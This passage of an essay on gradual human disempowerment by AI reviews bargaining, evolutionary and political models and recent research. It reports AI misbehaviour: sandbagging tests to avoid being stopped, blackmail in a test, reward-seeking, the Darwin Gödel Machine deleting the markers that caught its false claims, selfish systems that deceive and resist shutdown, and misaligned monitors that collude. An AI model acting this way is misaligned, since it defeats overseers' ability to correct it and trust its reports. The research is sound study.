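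Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something AI can't get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what AI depends on, such as chips. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches 92%, even if the AI cares about nobody. When its independence is only 50%, everyone else stays better off only if the AI cares about them a great deal. The groups differ because the example assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. Those assumptions are plausible for people who can easily replace one another, but without them the majority would also stay better off at 50%, even if the AI didn't care about them.

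### Why the rising party can't promise today's terms

If people expect to lose their leverage, they could try to agree on future terms while they still have it. But once the other side is stronger, it may have no reason to keep the agreement, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

Suppose AI could now produce 100 units with all the resources, but it leaves people 30% of them and so produces 70. If people let development continue, AI will become fully independent and could produce 1,000 units with all the resources. It promises to leave people 15%, which by then will be three times as productive in human hands as they are now. Both sides would gain, because AI would produce 850 units instead of 70 and people would have the equivalent of 45% of today's resources instead of 30%. But once AI is fully independent, it can break the promise and produce 1,000 by taking all the resources.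 If people foresee this, they stop development and neither side gains.

In Mohseni's example of this problem, if AI doesn't care about people at all, they stop development and leave both sides worse off in 65% of the future situations considered. If AI cares about people moderately, the figure rises to 86%, because they then have more to lose. It falls to zero only when AI cares almost entirely about people.

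A contract could solve the problem if it still bound AI later, when AI might be able to outwit whoever enforced it. People would have to make the contract while they could still stop development, since a later one would reflect AI's greater bargaining power. They would also need to know when their leverage was running out. But if people would stop any AI they knew was highly capable, a capable AI would have a reason to do badly on tests, whether or not it meant any harm.

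### Horses and mitochondria

Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after tractors and cars arrived, but most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared anyway. According to Smith, the scarce resources were city land for stables and the time people spent looking after the animals, both of which had become more valuable in other uses. Feed was less of a problem because food became cheaper.

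Suppose a horse does $3 worth of work a day and costs $4 a day to keep. Its work still has value, but its owner would save money by getting rid of it. In the terms of Mohseni's model, farmers became almost fully independent of horses, while each horse still needed nearly the same share of resources. Far fewer horses remain, and they are kept mostly because people are fond of them.

The comparison with people is imperfect because horses owned nothing. They could not invest in the machines that replaced them or vote to tax those machines, and their owners decided whether they bred. People whose labour lost its value could still live on income from capital, if they had any and the law continued to protect it. Smith assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and lists the possibility that AI will own itself as a separate worry.

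Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, seem to be a more hopeful example. They descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and they have survived inside much larger cells for more than a billion years. Mohseni says this is because the cell still needs what they do, and because most of their genes have moved into the cell's nucleus, which gives the cell control over them. But a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work and no longer needed them.

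These cases fit the model and show that a weaker partner can survive for a very long time without keeping any control over its future. If people survived as mitochondria or farm animals have, they would have lost their influence. The cases don't show how likely the model's assumptions are to hold for AI.

### When AI has little reason to take what people have

In Mohseni's model, a fully independent AI leaves people resources only if it cares about them, because every unit left to people reduces the AI's own output. One objection is that an economy a million times larger than today's could support everyone in comfort with a tiny fraction of its output. Mohseni agrees, but points out that needing only a small share does not by itself give the AI a reason to provide it.

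Growth affects how much AI must care about people's welfare. Suppose AI is fully independent, has all the bargaining power, and has a capability of 1,000 in the model's units. If resources in human hands are ten times as productive as before AI, AI must give people's welfare more than 99.6% of the weight in its decisions. If those resources are also 1,000 times as productive as before, the required weight falls to 73%. These numbers depend on arbitrary units, but the comparison shows that growth helps only if it reduces what people need about as fast as it increases what AI can do with the same resources. That reduction has a limit, because people will still need some land and food.

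A second objection is that an AI that no longer needs people might leave them alone. Mohseni recounts an argument by the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that self-sufficiency also removes much of the reason to harm people. Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get everything it wants without touching what people have. People would then keep their pre-AI standard of living, though not their share. Whether an AI could get what it wants this way depends on niche overlap, the extent to which it needs the same resources as people, since even an AI with no hostility could outbid them for land and electricity. People who want to be able to correct AI, and not only to consume, would still need an AI that cared enough to accept correction.

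The result also assumes that AI has goals of its own and that more resources always serve them. In Mohseni's simulations, AI had to be almost perfectly aligned with people in 42% of cases when the value it placed on resources grew with its capability, and in none when that value stayed fixed. An AI that could fully achieve its goal would lose nothing by leaving the remaining resources to people. The model excludes that case because it assumes AI's output always rises with its resources. Competition might favour AI systems with open-ended goals, and Mohseni finds that systems that keep more for themselves spread unless something penalises them.

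If AI has no goals of its own and only does what its owners want, people would bargain with the owners, and the condition for exchange would be the same. A company or government that can produce 95% of its output without the rest of the population gains nothing by giving those people more than 5% of the resources. Most people would then depend on how much the owners cared about them, or on laws the owners could not escape.

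## Which AI systems spread, and whether they benefit people

Once AI systems no longer need people, how people fare depends on whether those systems or their owners care about them. Developers have a lot of control over how each system behaves, but less over which systems become common. The systems that attract the most money and computing power end up doing most of the work. If helping people makes a system spread even slightly more slowly than others, its share will shrink.

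### Whether AI systems evolve

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals must differ in their traits, those differences must affect how many successors they leave, and successors must resemble the individuals they came from. These conditions do not require genes or living things.

AI systems meet the first condition, since models differ in skill, price and behaviour. They also meet the second, because companies run more copies of the models that customers prefer.

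The third condition is harder to judge. A copy of a model is almost perfect, but a new model may share little with the one it replaces, because the developer can train it from scratch on different data. However, developers often train new models on examples written by an older "teacher" model, and the new model can pick up the teacher's habits from them. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test. Both traits came largely from the teacher. Filtering out examples of bad behaviour often worked surprisingly poorly, so a model can inherit traits that its developer tried to remove. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts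 did not.

Weak inheritance slows evolution. Suppose the most-used models score 10 points above average on some trait. If their successors keep half of that difference, the average rises by 5 points per generation, but if developers start from scratch each time, it doesn't rise at all. How fully AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions therefore depends on how much developers carry over from one model to the next. We also can't tell from these conditions which traits will spread.

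### Selfish or domesticated

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that selfish traits will spread. He used "selfish" in the biological sense, for behaviour that helps a system multiply at the expense of others, intended or not. Companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI gain an advantage over more cautious rivals, so everyone comes under pressure to loosen restrictions. The systems that do best in this competition may be those that deceive people when doing so is useful, gather resources and are hard to switch off.

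Evolution has also produced a lot of cooperation, mostly among relatives or between partners who deal with each other repeatedly. Hendrycks doubted that this would protect people, because AI systems are far more similar to each other than to humans, and a much more capable system would gain little from exchanging favours with people.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that the development of AI looks more like domestication. Wolves became dogs because people kept the docile ones. Developers likewise choose which systems to keep, and they can plan ahead. Even a highly competitive market can favour obedient systems if customers want them. They agree with Hendrycks about one case, that of AI systems that go feral and reproduce without human supervision.

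The disagreement is therefore mostly about who selects AI systems. For now, companies and their customers do, which supports Boudry and Friederich's view. But they can select only for traits they notice and want, and customers want systems that serve their own interests. An AI that fully obeys a trading firm could help it take other people's savings. Domestication could therefore keep AI under human direction while most people still lost wealth or influence to those directing it.

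### Selection during training

Developers also select among behaviours while they train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring answers.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) follows this process with the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to track how the average of a trait changes:

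change in average trait = covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success

In training, reward determines reproductive success. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to earn more reward than others, even if the trait doesn't cause the higher reward. For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers begin with flattery, and these answers happen to be correct more often. If each round of training increases the weight of flattering answers by 10% relative to the others, their share rises to 21.6% after one round and 39% after ten, even though flattery itself earns no reward.

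The paper tests the equation in a simulation small enough to calculate every term exactly. It keeps the reward the same and varies only how common the trait is at the start and how strongly it correlates with good answers. Traits with a positive correlation spread and those with a negative correlation declined, and the equation's predictions closely matched both changes.

Van der Weij and colleagues develop a more detailed method, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. This would make domestication more reliable, because developers could find and change the part of training that produces an unwanted trait before the trait became common.

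One trait that worries researchers is reward-seeking, in which a model aims for whatever its grader will score highly rather than what the task was meant to achieve. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes this more likely. A trick that works on only one kind of task can spread only when that task comes up, while reward-seeking can spread on every task. With 100 equally common kinds of task, reward-seeking gets 100 times as many chances to spread as any single trick. In the toy model, it can outcompete these tricks even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough.

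The experimental evidence is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of o3 that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Versions with more reinforcement learning more often did what the grader would reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original result, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

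Developers can also use the same process to make good traits more common. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. In one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the improvement carried over to situations not covered in training. The results were much weaker in the other models they tried, perhaps because newer models had less room to improve. This kind of domestication works at least sometimes, but we don't know whether the traits would last if systems without them spread faster.

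### How helping people could work as insurance

Lo and Zhao use a model of coevolution to ask whether helpful AI systems could outcompete others even if people did not directly control which systems multiply. A lineage of AI systems can contain both aligned copies, which spend part of their resources on people, and self-directed copies, which don't. A lineage's heritable trait is the fraction of its copies that are aligned.

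Each AI generation goes as follows.

1. In a normal generation, a self-directed copy earns enough to pay for a certain number of new copies, say two. An aligned copy gives up a fraction c of its resources to help people. If c is 10%, it pays for 1.8 new copies.
2. With probability p, a shared failure strikes instead. Copies in a lineage run on the same model and often in the same data centres, so one fault can disable all of them. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026, which gives an idea of how many copies one fault could affect.
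3. After a failure, disabled copies need somebody to restore them. If people prefer to restore the copies that helped them, alignment pays off at this point.

The table assumes that failures occur in 5% of generations, helping people reduces an AI's spread by 10%, people restore only aligned copies, and no AI can restore itself. Each restored copy leaves one successor.

| Aligned fraction of the lineage | Growth factor in a normal generation | Growth factor in a failure | Long-run growth per generation compared with the best mix |
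|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | dies out at the first failure |
| 10% | 1.98 | 0.10 | 4.1 points lower |
| 25% | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.0 point lower |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | best |
| 75% | 1.85 | 0.75 | 0.5 points lower |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.7 points lower |

The fully self-directed lineage grows fastest in 19 generations out of 20 and then disappears. A lineage in which every copy helps people recovers best from failures but gives up too much growth in normal times. The most successful lineage is one in which only some copies help people, which partially protects it against failures.

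To find the best mix, imagine raising the aligned fraction by 1% of itself, for example from 50% to 50.5%. Growth in a failure rises by 1%, and failures happen with probability p. Growth in a normal generation falls slightly, because the lineage now spends more on helping. The gain and the loss balance when the lineage's total spending on help, as a fraction of its resources, equals p. If the chance of failure is 5%, the lineage should spend 5% of its resources on helping people. Since each aligned copy spends 10%, half of the copies should be aligned. In general:

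best aligned fraction = p / c

The result, capped at 100%, is an upper limit on the alignment that restoration alone can sustain. If failures occurred in only one generation in 1,000, at most 1% of copies would help people when helping reduces a copy's reproduction by 10%. Greater reliability therefore weakens alignment in this model, because a lineage that rarely fails gains little from people's willingness to restore it.

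The insurance also depends on copies acting independently, so that a lineage can mix the two behaviours. If all copies within a generation behave the same way, selection favours either complete alignment or none.

### Why helping everyone isn't enough

AI that makes people healthier and richer improves the economy it depends on, because those people are better able to buy chips and repair data centres. Lo and Zhao prove that this isn't enough to make helpful systems spread if the benefits go to all lineages equally.

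Suppose one lineage spends 5% of its resources on public health and a rival spends nothing. People prosper and buy 10% more computing power for both. Both lineages grow faster, but the extra growth doesn't change the ratio between them. The helpful lineage still grows 5% less than its rival in each AI generation, so, as in the earlier example, its relative abundance falls to about 8% of its starting value over 50 generations. The self-directed lineage takes over while benefiting from public health spending it didn't contribute to.

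Helping must therefore bring something back to the lineage that helped. This depends on how accurately people can tell aligned copies from self-directed ones. Let k be the probability that people restore an aligned copy after a failure, and 1 − k the probability that they restore a self-directed one. Let R be the lineage's own capacity to restore its copies, divided by people's capacity. The best aligned fraction becomes:

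p / c − (1 − p) × (1 − k + R) / (2k − 1)

If this is negative, selection favours no alignment at all. The table keeps the 5% chance of failure and the 10% cost.

| Accuracy of human targeting (k) | AI can't restore itself | AI has 20% of people's capacity | AI has 40% of people's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% | 12% |
| 90% | 38% | 14% | 0% |
| 80% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

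Even when AI depends completely on people, alignment disappears if people identify aligned copies less than about 74% of the time. An AI that needs people's help has no reason to treat them well if it can get that help without doing so.

People can also reward aligned copies in normal times. If they correctly judge whether a copy is aligned 90% of the time, an aligned copy is 80 percentage points more likely to receive the reward than a self-directed one. A reward worth 12.5% of a copy's normal output then offsets the 10% it loses by helping, and selection favours complete alignment however rare failures are. This is the most hopeful result in the model, and it resembles an ordinary market, where customers pay for good service. But customers reward what benefits them, and much of the harm or benefit may affect other people.

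### How the insurance could lapse

A lineage can stop depending on people by investing in its own backups. Suppose helping people takes 10% of a copy's output, and people target restoration with 95% accuracy, so helping raises a copy's chance of being restored from 5% to 95%. Each 1% of output spent on helping then adds 9 percentage points. If spending that 1% on backups or repair robots would add more, selection favours a lineage that switches to them. The switch is abrupt. With a 5% chance of failure, the winning lineage spends about 4.5% of its output on securing restoration both before and after the switch, but people receive none of that output afterwards.

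Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can repair only a fixed number of copies and the AI population grows tenfold, each copy's chance of human help falls to a tenth of what it was. Suppose a lineage starts with 5% of people's restoration capacity, targeting is perfect, and the failure rate and cost are the same as in the table. Alignment then disappears once the population has grown about 10.5-fold. This applies to repairs that need workers on site, but not to software patches, which can restore every copy at once.

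People may also stop checking which AI systems are helpful. Checking takes effort, and everyone benefits from the resulting alignment, so each person would prefer to let others do it. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who check have fewer descendants than those who don't, and checking dies out unless it brings them enough private benefit. Even then, it survives only if enough people already do it, because a few people who check can't change which AI systems spread.

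Human inheritance is far too slow to explain a change in how companies test AI within a few years. But firms can copy each other's cost-cutting much faster, and a firm that pays for thorough checks is at a disadvantage if its competitors rely on those checks without paying for them.

### Whether there is enough help

Selection could favour some alignment and still leave people worse off. In the model, aligned activity makes the human population grow faster and self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. When there is no limit to these effects, the aligned fraction people need is:

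harm per self-directed copy / (harm per self-directed copy + benefit per aligned copy)

If a self-directed AI copy does half as much harm as an aligned copy does good, at least a third of the copies must be aligned for AI not to harm people on balance. Below that level, adding AI slows human population growth and eventually reverses it. If AI can also grow faster than the human population without human help, the human population shrinks towards zero. Extinction is a stronger result than displacement, and it depends on the assumption that self-directed AI lowers human population growth. Above a third, people keep growing in number, but their share could still fall.

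Timing also matters, because more people can do more repairs, which makes alignment more valuable to AI. Lo and Zhao simulate a case where the required aligned fraction is 32%. At first, there are too few people to do the repairs needed for that much alignment, but their numbers are growing. In one run, five shared failures in the first human generation slow AI down, and alignment passes the required level in the fourth. In another run with the same starting point, only one failure occurs, so AI grows too quickly, human numbers start to fall, and alignment disappears. Alignment reaches the required level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 simulated histories. The result depends on luck because the chosen assumptions make the two sides almost evenly matched.

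Lo and Zhao draw 400,000 random combinations of other assumptions to see how often conditions favour people. They vary the failure rate from 0.1% to 5% per AI generation, the cost of helping from 2% to 50%, and the required aligned fraction from 10% to 90%. They also vary how well people target their help, but assume throughout that AI can't restore itself and that people give no rewards in normal times.

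| Assumptions | Combinations with enough alignment |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.4% |
| Lower required aligned fraction | 5.5% |
| More accurate targeting | 10.4% |
| More frequent shared failures | 11.9% |
| Lower cost of helping | 20.1% |
| All four of these changes together | 99.7% |
| Baseline, plus a reward worth 20% of normal output | 36.4% |

The 2.4% is not the probability that people survive, because nobody has measured the rate of failures that would wipe out every AI copy that isn't restored, and the result changes from almost never to almost always within ranges that are hard to rule out. The baseline also assumes that AI depends completely on people. In a version of the model where human restoration capacity falls along with human numbers, an AI that depends completely on people can't drive them extinct, because failures destroy more of the AI population as people decline, and people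 then recover. Missing the required level is therefore most dangerous once AI can restore itself, and self-restoration also makes alignment less likely. If AI has 10% of people's restoration capacity, selection favours no alignment at all in 95% of the baseline combinations.

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Their most useful finding is the qualitative one that dependence, accurate targeting and help that doesn't take too many resources must all be present at once. Fixing one rarely makes up for a lack of the others.

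### How fast selection works

In other simulations by Lo and Zhao, alignment fades much more slowly than it did when it fell to 8% within one human generation. For 40 AI generations, people penalise AI for self-directed behaviour and reward it for helping. They then stop doing both, but still prefer to restore aligned copies after failures. During the next human generation, the average aligned fraction stays at 87% or higher in all three cases. It eventually settles at 48%, 38% and 20%, but takes between 12 and 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,100 years, to get close to those levels.

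The speeds differ because the growth advantages differ. In the fast case, a helpful lineage gets nothing in return for helping, so it shrinks by 5% relative to its rival in every AI generation. In the slow cases, helping earns some protection, and lineages with similar mixes grow at nearly the same rate. In the earlier table, a lineage with 75% aligned copies grows only 0.5 percentage points more slowly than the best mix. Over 50 AI generations, its abundance relative to the best mix falls by 22%, compared with 92% in the fast case.

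Slow decline gives people time to react, but it can also mislead them. In the case that ends at 20%, people need a third of the copies to be aligned. If they took a survey in the first few decades, they would find that far more than a third of the copies were aligned, and they might conclude that controls were no longer necessary.

These simulations also assume that a lineage keeps the behaviour it inherited. Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compares natural selection among fixed behaviours, the inherited learning described earlier, and self-directed search. In self-directed search, AI systems also try out variants of themselves and keep the best one before learning further.

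In the example, only one individual in 10,000 starts with the right behaviour for the new conditions. Learning closes 10% of the remaining gap in each generation, and a single variant closes up to half of it. The table shows how long it takes to recover 99% of the growth lost to the change. The last column assumes two AI generations per year.

| Method of adaptation | AI generations | Years |
|---|---|---|
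| Natural selection alone | 145 | 73 |
| Inherited learning | 22 | 11 |
| Learning and search with one variant | 6.2 | 3 |
| Learning and search with ten variants | 3.9 | 2 |

Natural selection is slow mainly because a rare type takes many generations to become common. If the right behaviour were 100 times rarer, natural selection would need about 57 more generations, while the other two methods would hardly slow down because they don't need anyone to have the right behaviour at the start. Learning beats natural selection in the long run only if it is effective enough, which in this example means closing at least 7.8% of the gap per generation.

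If AI systems can learn which behaviour brings them more computing power, alignment could erode within years of controls ending, or spread within years if people rewarded it. Faster adaptation strengthens the effect of whatever incentives exist, so people have less time to correct mistakes in them.

Search also goes wrong if it optimizes for the wrong measure. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that modifies its own code and keeps the changes that score well, was supposed to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One of its descendants got a perfect score by deleting the markers the test used to detect these false claims. With more variants to try, the search would only have found such a shortcut sooner.

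Natural selection can eventually correct this kind of error, because systems with better behaviour outgrow the others regardless of their test scores, but this may take a very long time. If the best behaviour is to choose one action 60% of the time and the test rewards choosing it 55% of the time, systems that match the test have a disadvantage of only about 0.5% per generation. A better-adapted lineage that starts as one in 10,000 would need about 1,800 generations to reach half of the population. Selection also favours whatever multiplies fastest, which may not be what people want.

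### When penalties protect helpful systems

People can also make selfish behaviour costly. Mohseni, whose bargaining model treats AI as a single party, also considers a population of AI variants that compete with each other. Each grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. Aligned variants leave some share of the resources to people, and misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors sometimes detect a misaligned variant and remove part of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if:

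chance of detection × fraction of resources removed < share that aligned variants leave to people

Suppose aligned variants leave 10% of their resources to people. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take away 30% of their resources, the expected penalty is 15% and misaligned variants die out. If the detection rate falls to 30%, the expected penalty is only 9%. A misaligned variant then keeps 91% of its resources on average and an aligned one keeps 90%, a growth advantage of 1.1% per period. Starting from 1% of the population, misaligned variants would reach half in about 416 periods, compared with 44 without monitoring.

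The more aligned variants give to people, the larger the expected penalty on misaligned variants must be to stop them from spreading. If aligned variants left half of the resources to people, the penalty would have to exceed 50%. When several AI systems care about people, each benefits from what the others give and can give less itself, and those that give less grow faster. One very generous AI therefore can't protect people if its competitors keep growing faster than it does.

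Mohseni defines a penalty as any loss that falls on misaligned variants, including a developer retiring a model or customers abandoning it. Domestication, as Boudry and Friederich describe it, therefore works when these penalties are large and reliable enough. They disagree with Hendrycks partly about how large the penalties would be once companies were racing each other and AI systems were better at hiding what they do.

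Companies may also use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. In Mohseni's model, this creates a tipping point, because misaligned monitors don't report misaligned variants. When people do 10% of the monitoring and the expected penalty is 15% if all monitors are aligned, misaligned variants die out if they make up less than a third of the population. If they make up more than a third, they take over because too few aligned monitors remain. Monitors from outside the population would avoid this problem.

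A larger penalty for self-directed behaviour isn't always safer. If the penalty is too weak, the behaviour is still advantageous. But Lo and Zhao show that when the penalty is very strong and tests sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake, selection can favour systems that only look helpful or that escape testing altogether.

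## Whether political influence follows economic share

People can penalise harmful AI systems only while they have the authority to do so. The fifth premise of the displacement argument is that this authority shrinks along with people's share of the economy.

### Four shares that can move apart

Whether a group has influence depends on four shares, which need not rise and fall together:

1. Work: how much of the economy's output the group produces.
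2. Ownership: how much of the land, companies and machines belongs to it.
3. Decisions: how many of the choices about money, staff and policy it makes.
4. Votes and legal authority: its part in choosing governments and in making and enforcing laws.

Suppose people own every AI system in a country, but AI does 95% of the work and makes 90% of business decisions. According to Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, the top 10% own 93% of all equities. The table assumes that AI ownership is just as unequal, that people divide the remaining work evenly, and that they make the remaining business decisions in proportion to what they own.

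| Share of | AI systems | Richest tenth of people | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 95% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Ownership | 0% | 93% | 7% |
| Business decisions | 90% | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| Votes | 0% | 10% | 90% |

People have lost no ownership to AI, but the average member of the richest tenth owns about 120 times as much as the average person outside it. Because shareholders get one vote per share, the richest tenth would control the companies. Everyone else could outvote them nine to one in an election and tax what they own. The owners also depend on the law, because their shares have value only while courts and police enforce their ownership.

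The decisions row is harder to interpret. One choice about the rules an AI must follow can settle thousands of later choices, so owners who set those rules might keep nearly all the influence while making few decisions. But if they can't understand what the AI is doing, their approval may be only a formality. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the second possibility. In their relative disempowerment scenario, AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, until almost all activity might serve purposes that mean nothing to people.

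In this example, most people have no work to withhold and little property, so their influence comes almost entirely from their votes. Premise 5 depends on whether voting still gives people influence when they have little else to bargain with.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would be enough. People influence institutions openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but institutions also have to treat people reasonably well because they need people to function. The researchers suggest that this dependence may matter more, and that we overlook it because it has always existed. The table lists their main examples.

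| What institutions need | How the need protects people | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes from citizens | Governments gain from educating people and helping them prosper | Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders or side with protesters | Machines do the watching and fighting |
| Officials and judges | They use their own judgement, and others can question them | AI drafts and interprets laws that people struggle to follow |
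| Workers and customers | Firms have to pay people and make what they want | Firms use AI workers, and people have less to spend |
| People who spread ideas | Ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out with them | AI systems create ideas and pass them on |

The first row helps explain why even dictatorships have built schools. South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and Kulveit and colleagues see this as a substantial reason both became democracies about two generations later.

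The last row already has a small real example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as an emotional and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. The harm was slight. Sydney spread partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it.

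Humans could lose political influence this way even if AI has no goals of its own. For example, a finance minister who shifts taxes from wages to AI profits may only be trying to balance the budget.

### How losses spread

If AI weakened people's position in the economy, they could try to use the state to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state in this way could make people more vulnerable, because economic power can also influence the state and culture. For example, the tobacco industry used its profits for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes.

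When people lose their jobs, state support can replace their income, but the government no longer depends on their taxes. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 and pays $10,000 in tax. If the government treats her so badly that she stops working, it loses $10,000 a year. Now suppose she loses her job to AI, and the government pays her $30,000 a year from a tax on AI profits. She has as much to spend as before, but the government would save $30,000 a year by cutting her off.

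The government wouldn't necessarily cut her off, since she and millions like her could vote it out. But more now depends on the vote, and AI companies have more money to spend on influencing it.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already live largely on income that most of their citizens don't produce. Many of them sell oil. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could put other governments in the same position. A ruler whose money comes from oil has little financial reason to build good schools, and the same would be true of a ruler whose money came from data centres.

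One proposal is to watch where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and mining supplies about a third of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's. The comparison has limits, because Norway and Congo get similar fractions of their revenue from natural resources, yet Norway is among the best-governed countries in the world and most Congolese live in extreme poverty.

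Dictatorships with similar resource income also differ in how well they provide for their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly over $8,000 per person from resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy support with public services. Drago and Laine reply that surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could remove that threat.

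Researchers disagree about how often oil does political damage. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner describe a large literature arguing that oil makes a state more likely to be autocratic, to have weak institutions and to suffer civil conflict. Michael Ross's 2001 study is the best known. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no tendency for resource wealth to make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered that the effect appeared only after governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s and began to collect most of the profits. If they are right, oil's political effect depends on who receives the money, and the same would be true of AI.

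Most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine themselves cite this finding, which is the most relevant one for today's democracies. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. Established democracies would likewise have working institutions when AI income arrived.

AI could still be harder to withstand than oil. Oil states show that governments can neglect people they don't tax, but these states need people to run their ministries and staff their armies. They also have a reason to develop other industries, because the oil will run out. A government with enough capable AI would have neither that need nor that reason.

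### Whether people would stay passive

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes a different step of the argument. Jedlička accepts that people could lose influence in roughly this way, but denies that it would happen without serious opposition. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes feedback between institutions that makes each loss worse. Jedlička argues that feedback would also run in the other direction, as people who feel threatened by AI organise against it and change how it develops.

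The expectation of advanced AI could change society enough to redirect the technology before AI becomes very capable. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". It could even prevent the AI that people were expecting.

Workers have fought back against new technology before. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, so they may find it easier to organise than the Luddites did. Jedlička also expects countries to respond differently, which makes it less likely that people will lose influence everywhere at once.

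However, the Luddites and the Swing rioters lost. Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. AI would also have defenders, because many people would work for AI companies or depend on them for income.

Differences between countries may not protect people for long either. Suppose a country produces half of the world's output and restricts AI, which lowers its growth by 2 percentage points a year. If growth elsewhere is unchanged, the country's share falls to a third in about 35 years. Its people would keep control of their own institutions, but those institutions would govern a shrinking share of the world economy.

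Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice and resist. They reply that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, and that automated security forces would make protest less effective. Both sides could be right about different periods, because resistance is most likely to work early, while a strike still stops production and police officers can still refuse to break it up.

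### Power and votes without wealth

In many historical cases, political power didn't match economic share. Until 1832, the almost uninhabited English village of Old Sarum elected two members of Parliament, while the industrial town of Manchester elected none. Agriculture shrank from about a third of Britain's national income in 1801 to less than a tenth in 1901, yet the House of Lords, which hereditary landowners dominated, could still veto most laws. Some of these lords had other sources of wealth, so the decline of farming overstates their economic losses, but they clearly kept their legal power after the agricultural economy it came from had shrunk.

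The Lords' political power fell much faster than their economic position, which had been declining for a century. They rejected the government's budget in 1909 and lost their veto in 1911, less than two years later, after the king agreed to appoint enough new members to outvote them.

People without property have also gained the vote. Britain extended it to all men over 21 in 1918, after relying on millions of them as soldiers. India's first general election, in 1951 and 1952, was open to every adult, although most Indians were poor and fewer than one in five could read. Both groups owned little, but they did most of their countries' work and could refuse to fight or cooperate. These cases are good evidence that people can have political influence without wealth, but much weaker evidence that they would keep it if they also had no labour to withhold.

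Economic importance doesn't guarantee political influence. In Louisiana, the number of black citizens registered to vote fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, after the state introduced literacy and property tests. Plantation owners depended on black workers throughout. This counts against the idea that institutions serve whoever they rely on, and it also shows how quickly people can lose a legal right when nobody with power enforces it.

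Retired people may be the closest match to a population that AI has replaced. They do little paid work, but elected governments are very reluctant to cut their pensions. Still, many own homes and have savings, and younger voters protect pensions partly because they expect to need them, which AI systems and their owners would not.

### What voters did in November 2026

The American elections of November 2026 tested whether votes can still constrain AI companies. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures on data centres in ten states. Voters favoured limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, 2026). They approved five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month pauses. Nine of the 40 results had no legal force, including seven in which voters declined to express support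 for data centres.

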